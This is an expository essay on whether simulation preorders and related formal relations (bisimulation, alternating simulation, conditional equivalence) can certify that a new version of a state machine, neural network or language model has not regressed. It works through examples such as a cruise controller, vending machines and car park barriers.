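# Simulation preorders as a test of behavioural regression between AI model versions

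## State machines, neural networks and the meaning of regression

The simulation preorder relates two state machines when one can match every step the other takes, for as long as the other runs. Engineers use it to certify that a new version of a component still does what the old version did. Developers of neural networks usually judge a new version by its average score on a set of test questions, which is much weaker evidence that old behaviour is preserved. Whether the simulation preorder can also be used for neural networks depends partly on mathematics and partly on what "getting worse" means.

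### A cruise control in two versions

A transition system is a set of states with labelled steps between them. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, call the state a summary of the past, because it holds everything about earlier inputs that still affects how the system will react. A counter at a parking garage with M spaces needs only the number of cars inside, not the order in which they arrived, so it has M + 1 states. A transition system with finitely many states is a finite-state machine. Other systems have infinitely many states, such as an integrator, which adds up a continuously varying signal and has a real number as its state.

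The example used throughout is a controller for a car's cruise control from Magee and Kramer's *Model-Based Design*, which first presents the controller with a fault and then repairs it. The controller is inactive while the engine is off and active once the engine runs. It starts cruising when the driver presses "on" and goes to standby when the driver presses "off", the brake or the accelerator. It sends commands to a second component, the speed control, which sets the throttle. The table gives the controller's response to each signal in each state, with a dash where it ignores the signal.

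| State | Engine on | Engine off | "On" | "Resume" | "Off", brake or accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | clear speed, go to active | – | – | – | – |
| Active | – | go to inactive | record speed, enable control, go to cruising | – | – |
| Cruising | – | **old:** go to inactive; **new:** disable control, go to inactive | record speed, enable control | – | disable control, go to standby |
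| Standby | – | go to inactive | record speed, enable control, go to cruising | enable control, go to cruising | – |

The two versions differ in one cell. If the driver switches the engine off while cruising, the old controller goes inactive without sending a stop command, so the speed control stays enabled in a parked car.

The controller is an input-output automaton, a transition system whose actions are either inputs, which the environment chooses, or outputs, which the component chooses. Here the driver's signals are inputs and the commands are outputs. One input may lead to several outputs, as "on" does in the table, or to none, as a second press of the brake does. Radboud University's *Interface Automata* gives this as the reason for treating inputs and outputs as separate actions, since the older Mealy machine produces exactly one output for each input.

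Lynch and Tuttle (1988), in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, also require that an automaton never block an input, though it may restrict when it produces an output. A system that accepts every input in every state is input-complete. The table is input-complete because its dashes mark ignored signals, and ignoring a signal is one way of accepting it. University of Ottawa's *Introducing input-output into LTS* objects that including this requirement in the definition often specifies too much, because hardware designers deliberately leave the response to some inputs open.

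The cruise control shows what can happen without it. In Magee and Kramer's formal model, which is stricter than the table, the speed control has no step for the command "clear speed" while it is enabled. If the driver of the old version switches the engine off while cruising and then starts it again, the controller must next clear the stored speed. The speed control cannot take that step, so the controller is stuck. From then on the model permits only speed readings and throttle changes, and pressing the brake has no effect.

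A trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs seen from outside during one run, without the states. In the old version, starting the engine, pressing "on" and switching the engine off gives the trace *engine on, clear speed, on, record speed, enable control, engine off*. In the new version, the same inputs give a trace that ends with *disable control*.

*Model-Based Design*, a set of course slides from the University of Southern Denmark, uses the same example and begins with three sensible questions: whether pressing "on" enables the control, whether the brake disables it, and whether "resume" enables it again. The old version passes all three checks. The fault appeared only when a program searched all the possible traces and printed the one that leads to it. An exhaustive search of a finite machine includes the traces that no tester thought to check.

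A system is deterministic if its state and input fix its output and next state, as they do for both controllers, and nondeterministic otherwise. Lynch and Tuttle's example of a nondeterministic system is a candy machine whose second button yields either a Heath bar or an Almond Joy, with the machine determining which. Such nondeterminism need not involve chance. Often it represents a decision that the designer has left open, and many results proved about the loose description then hold for every machine that narrows the choice.

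### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the notation of *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a layer consists of a table of weights **A**, a list of biases **b** and an activation function *f*, and it maps an input **x** to *f*(**Ax** + **b**). Each unit of the layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, adds its bias and applies *f*. A common choice for *f* is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large body of examples.

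Bollig gives a network small enough to follow on paper. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

Since h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. For the inputs 3 and 2, the units give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3.

Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights:

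h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

It is harder to see what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the first network, and a developer who replaced the first with it and tried those three inputs might well be satisfied. But the last line only adds non-negative terms to 0.07, so the output can never fall below 0.07. For the inputs −5 and −5, the first network returns −5 and the second returns 0.07. A reader can spot this from the formula when the network has three units, but reading the formula is impractical when it has billions of weights.

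A network of this kind has no memory. As a transition system it would have one state and a separate step for each of infinitely many inputs. A recurrent network does have memory. It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries along a list of numbers, its hidden state **h**, which it updates at every step:

**h**ₜ = L_in(**h**ₜ₋₁, **x**ₜ), **y**ₜ = L_out(**h**ₜ)

Here L_in and L_out are layers like those above, **x**ₜ is the item read at step t and **y**ₜ is the output. Bollig remarks that it can be useful to view such a network as an infinite automaton, and the terms used for the cruise control also apply to it. The hidden state is a state in Lee and Seshia's sense. The network is deterministic because the formulas return exactly one new state and one output, and input-complete because they do so for every input. Unlike the cruise control, the network can't be written as a table, because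 its hidden state is a list of real numbers and no table has a row for every such list.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, counting both the user's text and the model's own output so far. Most current language models are transformers, which compute each prediction from all the tokens in the window instead of carrying a single hidden state forward.

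For each token i in the vocabulary the network produces a score sᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If there were only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program that runs the model then samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Before applying softmax, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature, and a lower temperature makes the draw less random. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 87 per cent. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

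A language model also roughly fits the automaton vocabulary. The state is the text in the window, the user's tokens are inputs and the generated tokens are outputs. Under greedy decoding the system is deterministic. Under sampling it is nondeterministic, with a known probability for each choice, so one version may give both a good and a bad answer to the same question. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) therefore compares old and new models under greedy decoding, so that a difference between two answers comes from the update and not from sampling.

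### When a new version is worse

A behavioural regression is a case in which the old version of a model behaved acceptably and the new version does not. If the new version fails a question that the old version also failed, the failure may be serious, but it is not a regression.

A difference in behaviour is not by itself a regression either. The repaired cruise control behaves differently from the old one, and drivers are better off. If the two versions had appeared in the opposite order, the same cell of the table would have been a regression. The case is less clear for Lynch and Tuttle's two candy machines, which are identical except that the second never dispenses a Heath bar. An update from the first to the second only narrows the range of bars the machine may dispense. A customer who was owed "a bar" has lost nothing, but one who kept pressing the button in the hope of a Heath bar has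 lost any chance of getting one. Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable, because comparing the two machines cannot settle which customer is right.

For learned models, that decision usually takes the form of an answer key. Sheng and Lu gave a school arithmetic problem to two successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen language model. A teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15. The old version correctly answered 7425. The newer one answered 2925, the result of counting the weekday classes once instead of five times. A negative flip is a test item that the old model answers correctly and the new model answers wrongly.

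Negative flips can hide behind a rising average. Suppose that two versions of a model take a test of ten items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| New | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |

The score rises by ten points, which a release note would report as an improvement. But items 5 and 6 are negative flips, so the product is now worse for a user who relied on the model for those two tasks. The change in score reflects only the difference between gains and losses, here three minus two. An update with anywhere from zero to three negative flips could have produced the same two scores. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which follows individual test items through successive revisions of a prompt, therefore reports churn, the extent to which behaviour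 changed, separately from the net change in accuracy. In the example, half of the answers changed, but the net gain was one item.

Even an item-by-item comparison sometimes misses a regression. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared versions of a classifier that judges how two sentences are related, such as whether the second follows from the first. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46 to 73 per cent. They then took 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly and added extra spaces, which should not change the answer. The old version kept its answer in 69 per cent of these cases and the new version in only 45 per cent. None of these examples counted as a negative flip in the original test set, which did not contain the altered inputs.

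The cruise control has no such hidden region. It has four states and seven signals, so an engineer who has compared the two versions on all 28 combinations knows how they differ on every possible sequence of signals, because every sequence passes through only those four states. A finite-state check can thus give a guarantee over infinitely many input sequences. Is any similar guarantee possible for a new version of a learned model, when nobody can list its states or inputs?

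## The simulation preorder and what it guarantees

The definition of simulation sets no limit on the number of states or inputs, so in principle it covers a recurrent network as well as a cruise control. Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, developed it in 1970 for a different purpose. Programmers often store data in a form that is fast to process but awkward to reason about. Milner gave an example in a handwritten memo, reproduced in *where simulation came from* (2025), of a program that replaces every occurrence of a character with a string. Replacing "o" with "bar" in "foo" gives "fbarbar". The task is easy to describe in terms of strings, but the program worked on arrays of characters, and stating what it should do to them was fiddly. Milner instead imagined an ideal program that used strings and showed that the real program simulates it, which means the real program is correct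 if the ideal one is.

### Matching one step at a time

Write s —a→ s′ when a system in state s can take a step with the visible label a and end up in state s′. Let R be a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a state of the old version and t is a state of the new one. R is a simulation if every pair (s, t) in it meets this condition:

for every step s —a→ s′ of the old version, the new version has a step t —a→ t′ such that (s′, t′) is also in R.

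The new version simulates the old one, written old ⪯ new, if some simulation contains the pair of start states. Groote and Martens (2024), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation*, define the relation on the states of a single system and compare two machines by placing them side by side as one system.

For the cruise control, a label consists of the driver's signal and the commands that follow it. Other systems, such as traffic lights, show an output for as long as they stay in a state. For these systems, the definition in *Correcting a Space-Efficient Simulation Algorithm* also requires related states to have the same label.

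The condition concerns one step from one pair of states, but it has consequences for entire runs. Suppose the old version starts with a step a. The new version can match it with a, and the two resulting states are again a pair in R, so the new version can also match the next step, and the one after that. Every trace of the old version is therefore a trace of the new version, which is called trace inclusion. Griffioen and Vaandrager, in *A Theory of Normed Simulations*, consider this the main reason simulations are useful: an engineer can establish trace inclusion for runs of any length by checking single steps.

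Many systems also take internal steps that are invisible from outside. *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) allows for these in its definition of a forward simulation, where one step of the old version may correspond to several steps of the new version, as long as the visible actions agree. The definition also allows several start states and requires each old one to be matched with a new one. Because one step may correspond to several, the check is no longer confined to single steps. Griffioen and Vaandrager note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given relation is a simulation of this kind. To address this, they attach a number to each pending answer. The number must fall whenever the answering system takes an internal step first, so the system cannot delay its answer indefinitely. The examples below have no internal steps.

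### Simulation as a game

The same definition can be stated as a two-player game, whose players Larsen, Schilling and Srba call the antagonist and the protagonist in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods*. The antagonist's token begins on the start state of the old version, and the protagonist's on the start state of the new version. In each round the antagonist moves along any available step, and the protagonist must then move along a step with the same label. A player who cannot move loses, and the protagonist wins if the game goes on forever.

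The new version simulates the old one exactly when the protagonist can win against every line of play. *Simulation Problems Over One-Counter Nets* (2016) explains that a simulation relation describes a winning strategy. The protagonist wins by keeping the two tokens on a pair in the relation.

In the cruise control, the antagonist can win in three rounds. It first starts the engine and then presses "on", and the repaired controller has the same responses to both moves as the old one. The antagonist then switches the engine off, which triggers no command in the old controller. The new controller can only answer with a step that includes *disable control*, so the protagonist loses. Exact simulation requires the new version to reproduce all of the old one's behaviour, including its faults, so the new controller does not simulate the old one even though the difference is the repair of a dangerous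 fault.

### Chaining certificates across versions

Every system simulates itself, because each state can be paired with itself and each step matched with itself. Simulation also carries across a series of versions. Suppose the relation R shows that version 2 simulates version 1, and Q shows that version 3 simulates version 2. We can pair a state s of version 1 with a state u of version 3 whenever some state t of version 2 has (s, t) in R and (t, u) in Q. If version 1 takes a step from s, version 2 has a matching step from t, and version 3 has a step from u that matches version 2's step. The new states are again linked through version 2, so version 3 simulates version 1.

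Simulation is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) uses the older term "quasi-ordering". Because simulation is transitive, a company that certifies each release against the previous one never has to compare release 10 with release 1. Negative flips, however, can accumulate. If each of nine updates causes two, release 10 may fail as many as 18 test items that release 1 passed. Simulation avoids this build-up only because it requires an exact match. A tolerance of ε at each update could add up in much the same way.

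A preorder may also hold in both directions between two systems that are not identical. Milner grouped together programs that simulate each other and regarded each group as an approximation to a single algorithm. Programs in the same group may differ in how they arrange their data or order their instructions.

### Computing the relation for a finite system

For finite systems, a program can find the largest simulation by elimination. It starts with all pairs of states whose outputs match, then deletes any pair in which the old version has a step that the new version cannot match. A deletion may remove a pair that another pair relied on, so the program repeats the check until a full pass deletes nothing.

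An old lamp and a new lamp each have one button. The old lamp has two states, *off* and *on*, and each press switches between them. The new lamp has three states, *off*, *on* and *dead*. A press takes it from *off* to *on* and from *on* to *dead*, where it stays dark no matter how many more times the button is pressed. The lamps are both lit or both dark in three pairs of states, written with the old lamp's state first: (*off*, *off*), (*on*, *on*) and (*off*, *dead*).

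| Pair (old, new) | Pair after one press | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (*off*, *dead*) | (*on*, *dead*), one lit and one dark | deleted in round 1 |
| (*on*, *on*) | (*off*, *dead*), already gone | deleted in round 2 |
| (*off*, *off*) | (*on*, *on*), already gone | deleted in round 3 |

The start pair (*off*, *off*) is removed, so the new lamp does not simulate the old one. The number of rounds is also the length of the shortest test that exposes the fault. The lamps look the same through two presses, but after the third the old one is lit and the new one is dark.

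Suppose the manufacturer repairs the new lamp so that a press in the third state turns the light on again. The pair (*off*, *dead*) then leads to (*on*, *on*), and the first pass deletes no pairs. The three pairs prove that the simulation holds for any number of presses, even though the new lamp still has one more state than the old one.

The procedure never deletes a pair that belongs to a simulation. Just before the first such deletion, all of that simulation's pairs would still be present, so every old step from the pair would have a match leading to one of them, and there would be no reason to delete it. The pairs that remain at the end also form a simulation, because the last pass has checked all of them. The result is therefore the largest simulation. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives a similar account of the largest bisimulation, a stricter relation under which each system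 must match every step of the other. It is a greatest fixed point, meaning the largest relation that another round of checking would leave unchanged, and successive rounds approximate it from above.

Faster algorithms save time by tracking which pairs have just failed and re-examining only the states one step before them, instead of rechecking every pair in every round. *Computing simulations on finite and infinite graphs* (Henzinger, Henzinger and Kopke, 1995) gives an algorithm with a running time proportional to mn for a system with n states and m steps. With a million states and ten million steps, that is on the order of 10¹³ operations. A table with one bit for each pair of states would take 125 gigabytes.

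Often, many states simulate each other and can be treated as one group. The algorithm in *An Efficient Simulation Algorithm based on Abstract Interpretation* (2007) replaces n in the running time with the number of these groups. If the million states fall into a thousand groups, the number of steps drops to about 10¹⁰. *Foundation for a Series of Efficient Simulation Algorithms* (Cécé, 2017) keeps this running time and cuts the memory in the same example to a few megabytes, ignoring constant factors and the storage of the system itself.

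Until recently, there was good reason to think that no algorithm could do much better than quadratic time. Groote and Martens showed how to turn a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into two automata, each handling half of the variables with roughly 2^(n/2) states. Some assignment makes the formula true exactly when a certain simulation fails. A simulation algorithm substantially faster than quadratic would therefore solve such formulas substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis was that this is impossible.

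In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute the hypothesis, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts. The argument for a quadratic lower bound relied on that hypothesis, so it no longer holds. But the argument translates formulas into automata, not automata into formulas, so a faster way to solve formulas does not give a faster way to check simulation. The refutation also has no practical effect yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

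Simulation can sometimes be proved even when there are infinitely many states, so that the pairs cannot all be listed. Henzinger and colleagues also gave a procedure that works with descriptions of whole sets of states and stops if the states fall into finitely many groups. People can also write the relation as a formula and prove the step condition for all pairs at once. In *Defining and Verifying Durable Opacity* (2020), Bila, Doherty and colleagues did this for software that must keep shared data consistent through a power failure, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked every step. They could state the relation because they knew what each variable in the software was for.

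### Equal traces, different machines

Simulation implies trace inclusion, but the converse is false. The standard counterexample can be described using vending machines with three actions, which are inserting a coin, pressing the tea button and pressing the coffee button. The machines are not input-complete, so a state may have no transition for a button.

| Machine | After a coin |
|---|---|
| Open | a state that accepts tea or coffee |
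| Split | either a state that accepts only tea or a state that accepts only coffee |
| Mixed | either a state that accepts tea or coffee, or a state that accepts only tea |

Each machine serves one drink and stops. All three have the same traces: nothing at all, *coin*, *coin, tea* and *coin, coffee*.

Open simulates Split because, after the coin, Open accepts both drinks and can match the next step from whichever state Split enters. But Split does not simulate Open. When the antagonist inserts a coin in Open, the protagonist must move Split's token to the tea state or the coffee state, and the antagonist then presses the button for the other drink, which Split cannot match. An update from Open to Split would leave the set of traces unchanged, so an engineer could not detect it by comparing complete lists of traces, but a customer who wants tea could insert a coin and find that the tea button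 does not work.

Simulation catches this fault but misses a milder form of it. Mixed simulates Open (Open ⪯ Mixed) because the protagonist can always answer the coin by choosing the state with both drinks. But the customer can't choose the state, and if the machine enters the tea-only state, the coffee button does not work. Open also simulates Mixed, so even a check in both directions passes.

Bisimulation distinguishes Open from Mixed. It requires a single relation under which each system matches every step of the other. In the game, the antagonist can choose which of the two tokens to move in each round. The antagonist first moves Mixed to its tea-only state, and the protagonist has to answer with Open's only coin step. The antagonist then switches to Open and presses coffee, which Mixed cannot match. Simulations in both directions need not form a bisimulation, because they may pair the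 states differently.

| Old version → new version | Same traces | New simulates old | Bisimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open → Split | yes | no | no |
| Split → Open | yes | yes | no |
| Open → Mixed | yes | yes | no |

Bisimulation is the strictest of these comparisons and takes the least computation to check. Larsen and colleagues give a running time of m log n, which in the example with a million states is a few hundred million operations instead of 10¹³. Checking whether two systems have the same traces is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Simulation lies between the two in both strictness and the computation it takes. According to *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, at most two rounds of a suitably modified simulation game can reproduce one round of the bisimulation game, so any method for checking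 simulation can also check bisimulation.

### When traces are enough

Split is a problem because the trace *coin* can lead to two different states. This cannot happen if the new version is deterministic, and Lynch and Vaandrager show that trace inclusion then implies simulation.

The proof pairs a state s of the old version with a state t of the new version whenever the same trace can lead to both. Suppose the trace β leads to s and t, and the old version takes a step a from s to s′. Then β followed by a is a trace of the old version, and by assumption it is also a trace of the new one. After β, the new version can only be in t, so t must have a step a, leading to some state t′. The same trace leads to s′ and t′, so they are also paired, and the relation is a simulation.

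The old version need not be deterministic. For the new version, the proof requires only that a state and a visible action together determine the next state, which is slightly weaker than determinism. Lynch and Tuttle's candy machine meets this condition, although its second button may yield either of two bars, because anyone who sees which bar comes out knows which state the machine is in.

Simulation is stricter still when both versions are deterministic and input-complete. Each version then has exactly one output sequence for each input sequence, so the new version simulates the old only if their outputs are identical. Old ⪯ new, new ⪯ old, trace equality and bisimulation are therefore equivalent. Both cruise controls are deterministic and input-complete, which is why changing a single cell of the table broke the simulation. Recurrent networks are too, so one simulates another exactly only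 if it returns the same numbers for every possible input sequence. Retraining would almost never produce such a network.

### Which properties survive an update

If old ⪯ new, the new version can do everything the old version can. For example, if the old machine has a trace in which it takes a coin and serves coffee, the new machine has that trace too. A larger system that contains the component can also still do everything it did before the update. Attie and Lynch (2016) prove in *Dynamic Input/Output Automata* that replacing a component with one that has at least the same traces preserves every trace of the whole system.

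Statements of the form "never does X" carry over in the opposite direction, from the new version to the old. If the new version never dispenses tea before a coin goes in, then neither does the old one, because every trace of the old version is also a trace of the new one. An engineer about to release an update usually needs to know whether the new version will also avoid something harmful that the old version has never done. Old ⪯ new does not guarantee this. In an extreme case, a new version with a single state that can take any action at any time simulates every system with the same actions, including a safe one.

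In Milner's argument about the real and the ideal program, a program that simulates a correct one is also correct. But the argument concerned sequential programs. When such a program has only one possible run for each input, if it can do the right thing, it will. Mixed has several possible runs, so it can serve coffee after a coin but won't necessarily do so every time.

If the old version never does X, an engineer can show that the new one never does either by checking new ⪯ old instead. Research on verification mostly uses this direction. Lynch and Vaandrager treat one system as an implementation and the other as a specification, and they prove that the implementation does only what the specification allows. But Larsen and colleagues point out that an implementation that does nothing also passes this test. For example, a vending machine that ignores every coin would satisfy a specification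 that forbids serving tea without payment.

Checking both directions rules out the machine that does anything and the machine that does nothing, but it still allows Mixed to replace Open. According to Larsen and colleagues, two systems that simulate each other satisfy the same statements about branching behaviour, as long as those statements do not switch between "in all continuations" and "in some continuation". The customer's requirement does switch: in *all* continuations after a coin, *some* next step serves coffee. Open meets this requirement, but Mixed does not.

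Bisimulation would preserve the requirement, but it also rules out every visible change, including the repair of the cruise control. Modal transition systems, which Larsen and Thomsen introduced, offer a compromise. The designer marks each step of the specification by hand as one that an implementation *may* or *must* have. In one of the survey's examples, accepting a coin and serving coffee are mandatory and tea is optional, so the specification excludes both the machine that does nothing and the machine that takes the coin and serves no drink. Alternating simulation instead relies on the division between inputs and outputs. The new version must accept every input that the old one accepted, and it may produce only outputs that the old one could produce.

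## When a simulation certificate rules out a regression

For deterministic, input-complete systems, old ⪯ new requires identical outputs, so a simulation certificate rules out every regression but also, as in the cruise control example, every repair. An exact check is therefore useful only for updates that should leave visible behaviour unchanged, such as a rewrite for speed.

### Backward compatibility and refinement

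For nondeterministic systems, the two directions of simulation differ. Old ⪯ new means that the new version can still do everything the old version could (backward compatibility). New ⪯ old means that the new version does only what the old version could have done (refinement).

A car park barrier has two states, *idle* and *busy*. When a driver inserts a ticket, the idle barrier becomes busy. It then produces one of its possible outputs and returns to idle. It accepts no input while busy. The old version may either raise the arm or call an attendant, and the table lists five possible replacements.

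| Version | Inputs accepted when idle | Possible outputs when busy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | ticket | raise, call |
| Overcharging | ticket | raise, call, charge twice |
| Silent | ticket | none |
| Closed | none | – |
| Card | ticket, card | raise |
| Attendant-only | ticket | call |

Overcharging passes old ⪯ new despite its harmful new output, and fails only new ⪯ old. But new ⪯ old holds for Silent, which takes the driver's ticket and leaves the arm down, and for Closed, which never takes a ticket.

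Checking both directions would reject these three versions, but it would also reject Card, which most car park operators would consider an improvement. Card fails old ⪯ new because it never calls the attendant, and new ⪯ old because it accepts a bank card.

### Treating inputs and outputs differently

Card causes trouble because both checks treat all actions alike. A driver wants the new barrier to accept at least what the old one accepted and to produce at most what the old one might have produced. Alternating simulation combines these two requirements. Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi introduced it in 1998 in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. They argued that if a component has to work whatever its environment does, a refined version must not constrain the environment.

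Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger applied the idea in 2001 to interface automata, which are input-output automata that need not accept every input. A component cannot block another's output, so it is an error for one to send an output that its neighbour cannot receive at that moment. The old cruise control makes this error when it sends "clear speed" to a speed control that is still enabled.

Let R be a set of pairs (t, s), where t is a state of the new version and s a state of the old one. Leaving out internal steps, R is an alternating simulation if every pair in it meets two conditions:

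- **Inputs:** if s accepts an input a, then t accepts it too, and for every step t —a→ t′ the old version has a step s —a→ s′ such that (t′, s′) is in R.
- **Outputs:** for every output step t —x→ t′, the old version has a step s —x→ s′ such that (t′, s′) is in R.

Card passes because it accepts tickets and its only output after a ticket is one that the old barrier could produce. Its behaviour after a card is unrestricted, because no driver could have relied on the old barrier's response to one. Overcharging fails the output condition and Closed fails the input condition. Henzinger's lecture slides, *Interface-based Design 4*, summarise the relation as a weaker assumption about inputs and a stronger guarantee about outputs. His example is a messaging component that makes a second attempt if the first fails. The refined version also accepts the input "once", which limits it to one attempt.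 He computes the relation by the same kind of elimination as for ordinary simulation, again in quadratic time.

*Interface Simulation Distances* (2012) describes alternating simulation as a game in which the antagonist picks either an input step of the old version or an output step of the new one, and the protagonist matches it in the other version. The protagonist therefore chooses where the new version goes after an input. This is harmless if each input leads to only one state. Otherwise, the vending machine Mixed, which sometimes ends up in a state without coffee, would again pass as a replacement for Open, because the protagonist can always choose the state with both drinks. The input condition above rejects Mixed because it covers every state the new version might enter. De Alfaro and Henzinger later avoided the issue by allowing only one next state for each input. Vogler and Lüttgen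 (2020), who compare 16 preorders for such systems in *A linear-time branching-time perspective on interface automata*, consider this restriction unnecessary and recommend the original definition.

### The weakest test for safe replacement

*An Algebraic Theory of Interface Automata* (Chilton, Jonsson and Kwiatkowska, 2014) addresses whether alternating simulation is stricter than necessary, starting from what an engineer wants from a replacement. An environment is safe for a component if the two can work together without a communication error. A replacement is safe if every environment that was safe for the old version is also safe for the new one.

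Their test compares traces. At every point the old version could have reached, the new version may produce only outputs the old one could have produced there, and it must accept every input that was safe to send to the old one. After an input the old version did not accept, the new version may do anything. They prove that this is the weakest preorder that guarantees safe replacement.

The first half of the proof is that if the new version passes, no environment that worked with the old version runs into an error with the new one. The second half is that if the new version fails, some environment works with the old version but fails with the new one. This environment can be built from the shortest trace that shows the failure. If the trace ends with an output that the old version could not have produced, the environment follows the trace but cannot receive that output. If the trace ends with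 an input that only the old version was sure to accept, the environment follows the trace and sends that input. The test therefore rejects exactly the updates that would break some working environment, so any looser or stricter test would give some wrong verdicts.

The theorem covers only environments that send the old component's own inputs. A larger system may already broadcast a signal that the old component did not receive. If the new component receives that signal and mishandles it, the replacement can fail despite passing the test.

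Alternating simulation is stricter than this. Suppose the old barrier selects its response, raising the arm or calling the attendant, as it takes the ticket, so it has two busy states with one output each. The new barrier has a single busy state and selects its response afterwards. The update fails alternating simulation because neither of the old busy states can match both outputs. But drivers see the same thing from both barriers, a ticket followed by one of two responses, and Chilton and colleagues treat two automata of this shape as equivalent.

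The vending machines Open and Split differed in the same way, but there the difference mattered because the *customer* chose between tea and coffee after inserting the coin. A machine that had already committed to one drink might be unable to serve the one chosen. At the barrier, the machine makes the choice. Whether an early decision is a regression depends on who makes the next move, which an ordinary simulation check does not take into account.

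The two tests agree for deterministic interface automata. For nondeterministic ones, Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019) argue in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* that it is hard to construct a realistic test that reveals a failure of alternating simulation from outside. Their own relation, which also compares traces, does not have this problem. A tester interacts with the new system until it refuses an input or the tester decides to stop. If the old version does not allow the resulting record, that single run proves that the new version fails.

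### Silence and progress

Silent still passes, because it accepts the ticket as the old barrier did and produces no output, forbidden or otherwise. Chilton and colleagues note that under their first relation, the most refined component is one that never does anything visible.

They therefore add a progress condition. A system is quiescent when it cannot produce an output until it receives another input. The new version may be quiescent after a trace only if the old one could have been quiescent after the same trace. A similar rule applies to internal activity, because otherwise a component could satisfy the condition by computing forever without producing output. Silent now fails because the old barrier always responded to a ticket.

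Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues (2024), in *Logical characterisations, rule formats and compositionality for input-output conformance simulation*, study a relation with a similar effect. The relation uses the same two conditions as the alternating simulation above but counts quiescence as an output, so the old version must also be able to match silence.

| Replacement | Old ⪯ new | New ⪯ old | Alternating simulation | With progress |
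|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | yes | no | no | no |
| Silent | no | yes | yes | no |
| Closed | no | yes | no | no |
| Card | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attendant-only | no | yes | yes | yes |

The last row shows a regression that these relations still allow. Attendant-only never raises the arm by itself, so every driver now waits for a member of staff. It passes because the old barrier sometimes called the attendant too, and the progress condition requires only that *some* output follows. A new version can therefore pass even if it always does the worst thing the old version sometimes did.

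### Agreement where the old version was right

All of these relations take the old version's behaviour as the standard, so they permit any fault the old version had and forbid any repair that introduces a new output. Even alternating simulation rejects the repaired cruise control, because the old controller could not output *disable control* at that point. To distinguish a repair from a regression, the check also needs a specification of correct behaviour.

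Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, build such a statement into a check for two versions of a function in the programming language C. They distinguish three kinds of equivalence:

- **Full equivalence:** both versions terminate on the same inputs and return the same outputs.
- **Partial equivalence:** the versions agree on every input on which the old one terminates.
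- **Conditional equivalence:** the versions agree on every input on which the old one satisfied a chosen property φ. In symbols, if old(x) satisfies φ, then new(x) = old(x).

Suppose φ requires the cruise control's speed control to be disabled whenever the engine is off. The old controller violates φ only on input sequences in which the driver switches the engine off while cruising. On all other sequences, the two controllers give identical commands, so the repair passes the conditional equivalence check. If the versions had appeared in the opposite order, the update would have failed, so the check distinguishes two cases that exact simulation treated alike.

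Conditional equivalence does not constrain the new version on inputs that the old version already got wrong. A new controller that opened the throttle when the engine went off would also pass. Exempting these inputs fits the definition of a regression, but someone has to check separately whether the repair is good. If φ means "matches the answer key", conditional equivalence is the same as having no negative flips on any possible input, not only on a set of test items.

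Charalambous and colleagues also allow comparing only part of the output. In their example, a function should subtract 2 from both the width and the height of a box. The old version leaves the height unchanged, and the new version fixes this. A second function calls the first and reads only the width. A program that compares the entire box reports the fix as a difference, but if it compares only the width, it finds no change for this caller.

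Their method describes the old function by a contract, a partial statement of what it does, such as "the new width is the old width minus 2". A language model proposes the contract, and a verification program rejects it unless the old function always satisfies it. The program then checks that every output the contract allows agrees with the new function's output on the part that matters. The old function's actual output is one of these, so it agrees too.

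The implementation uses a φ limited to errors such as out-of-bounds memory reads, division by zero and arithmetic overflow. It doesn't check whether the function computed the right result or detect a new version that runs forever.

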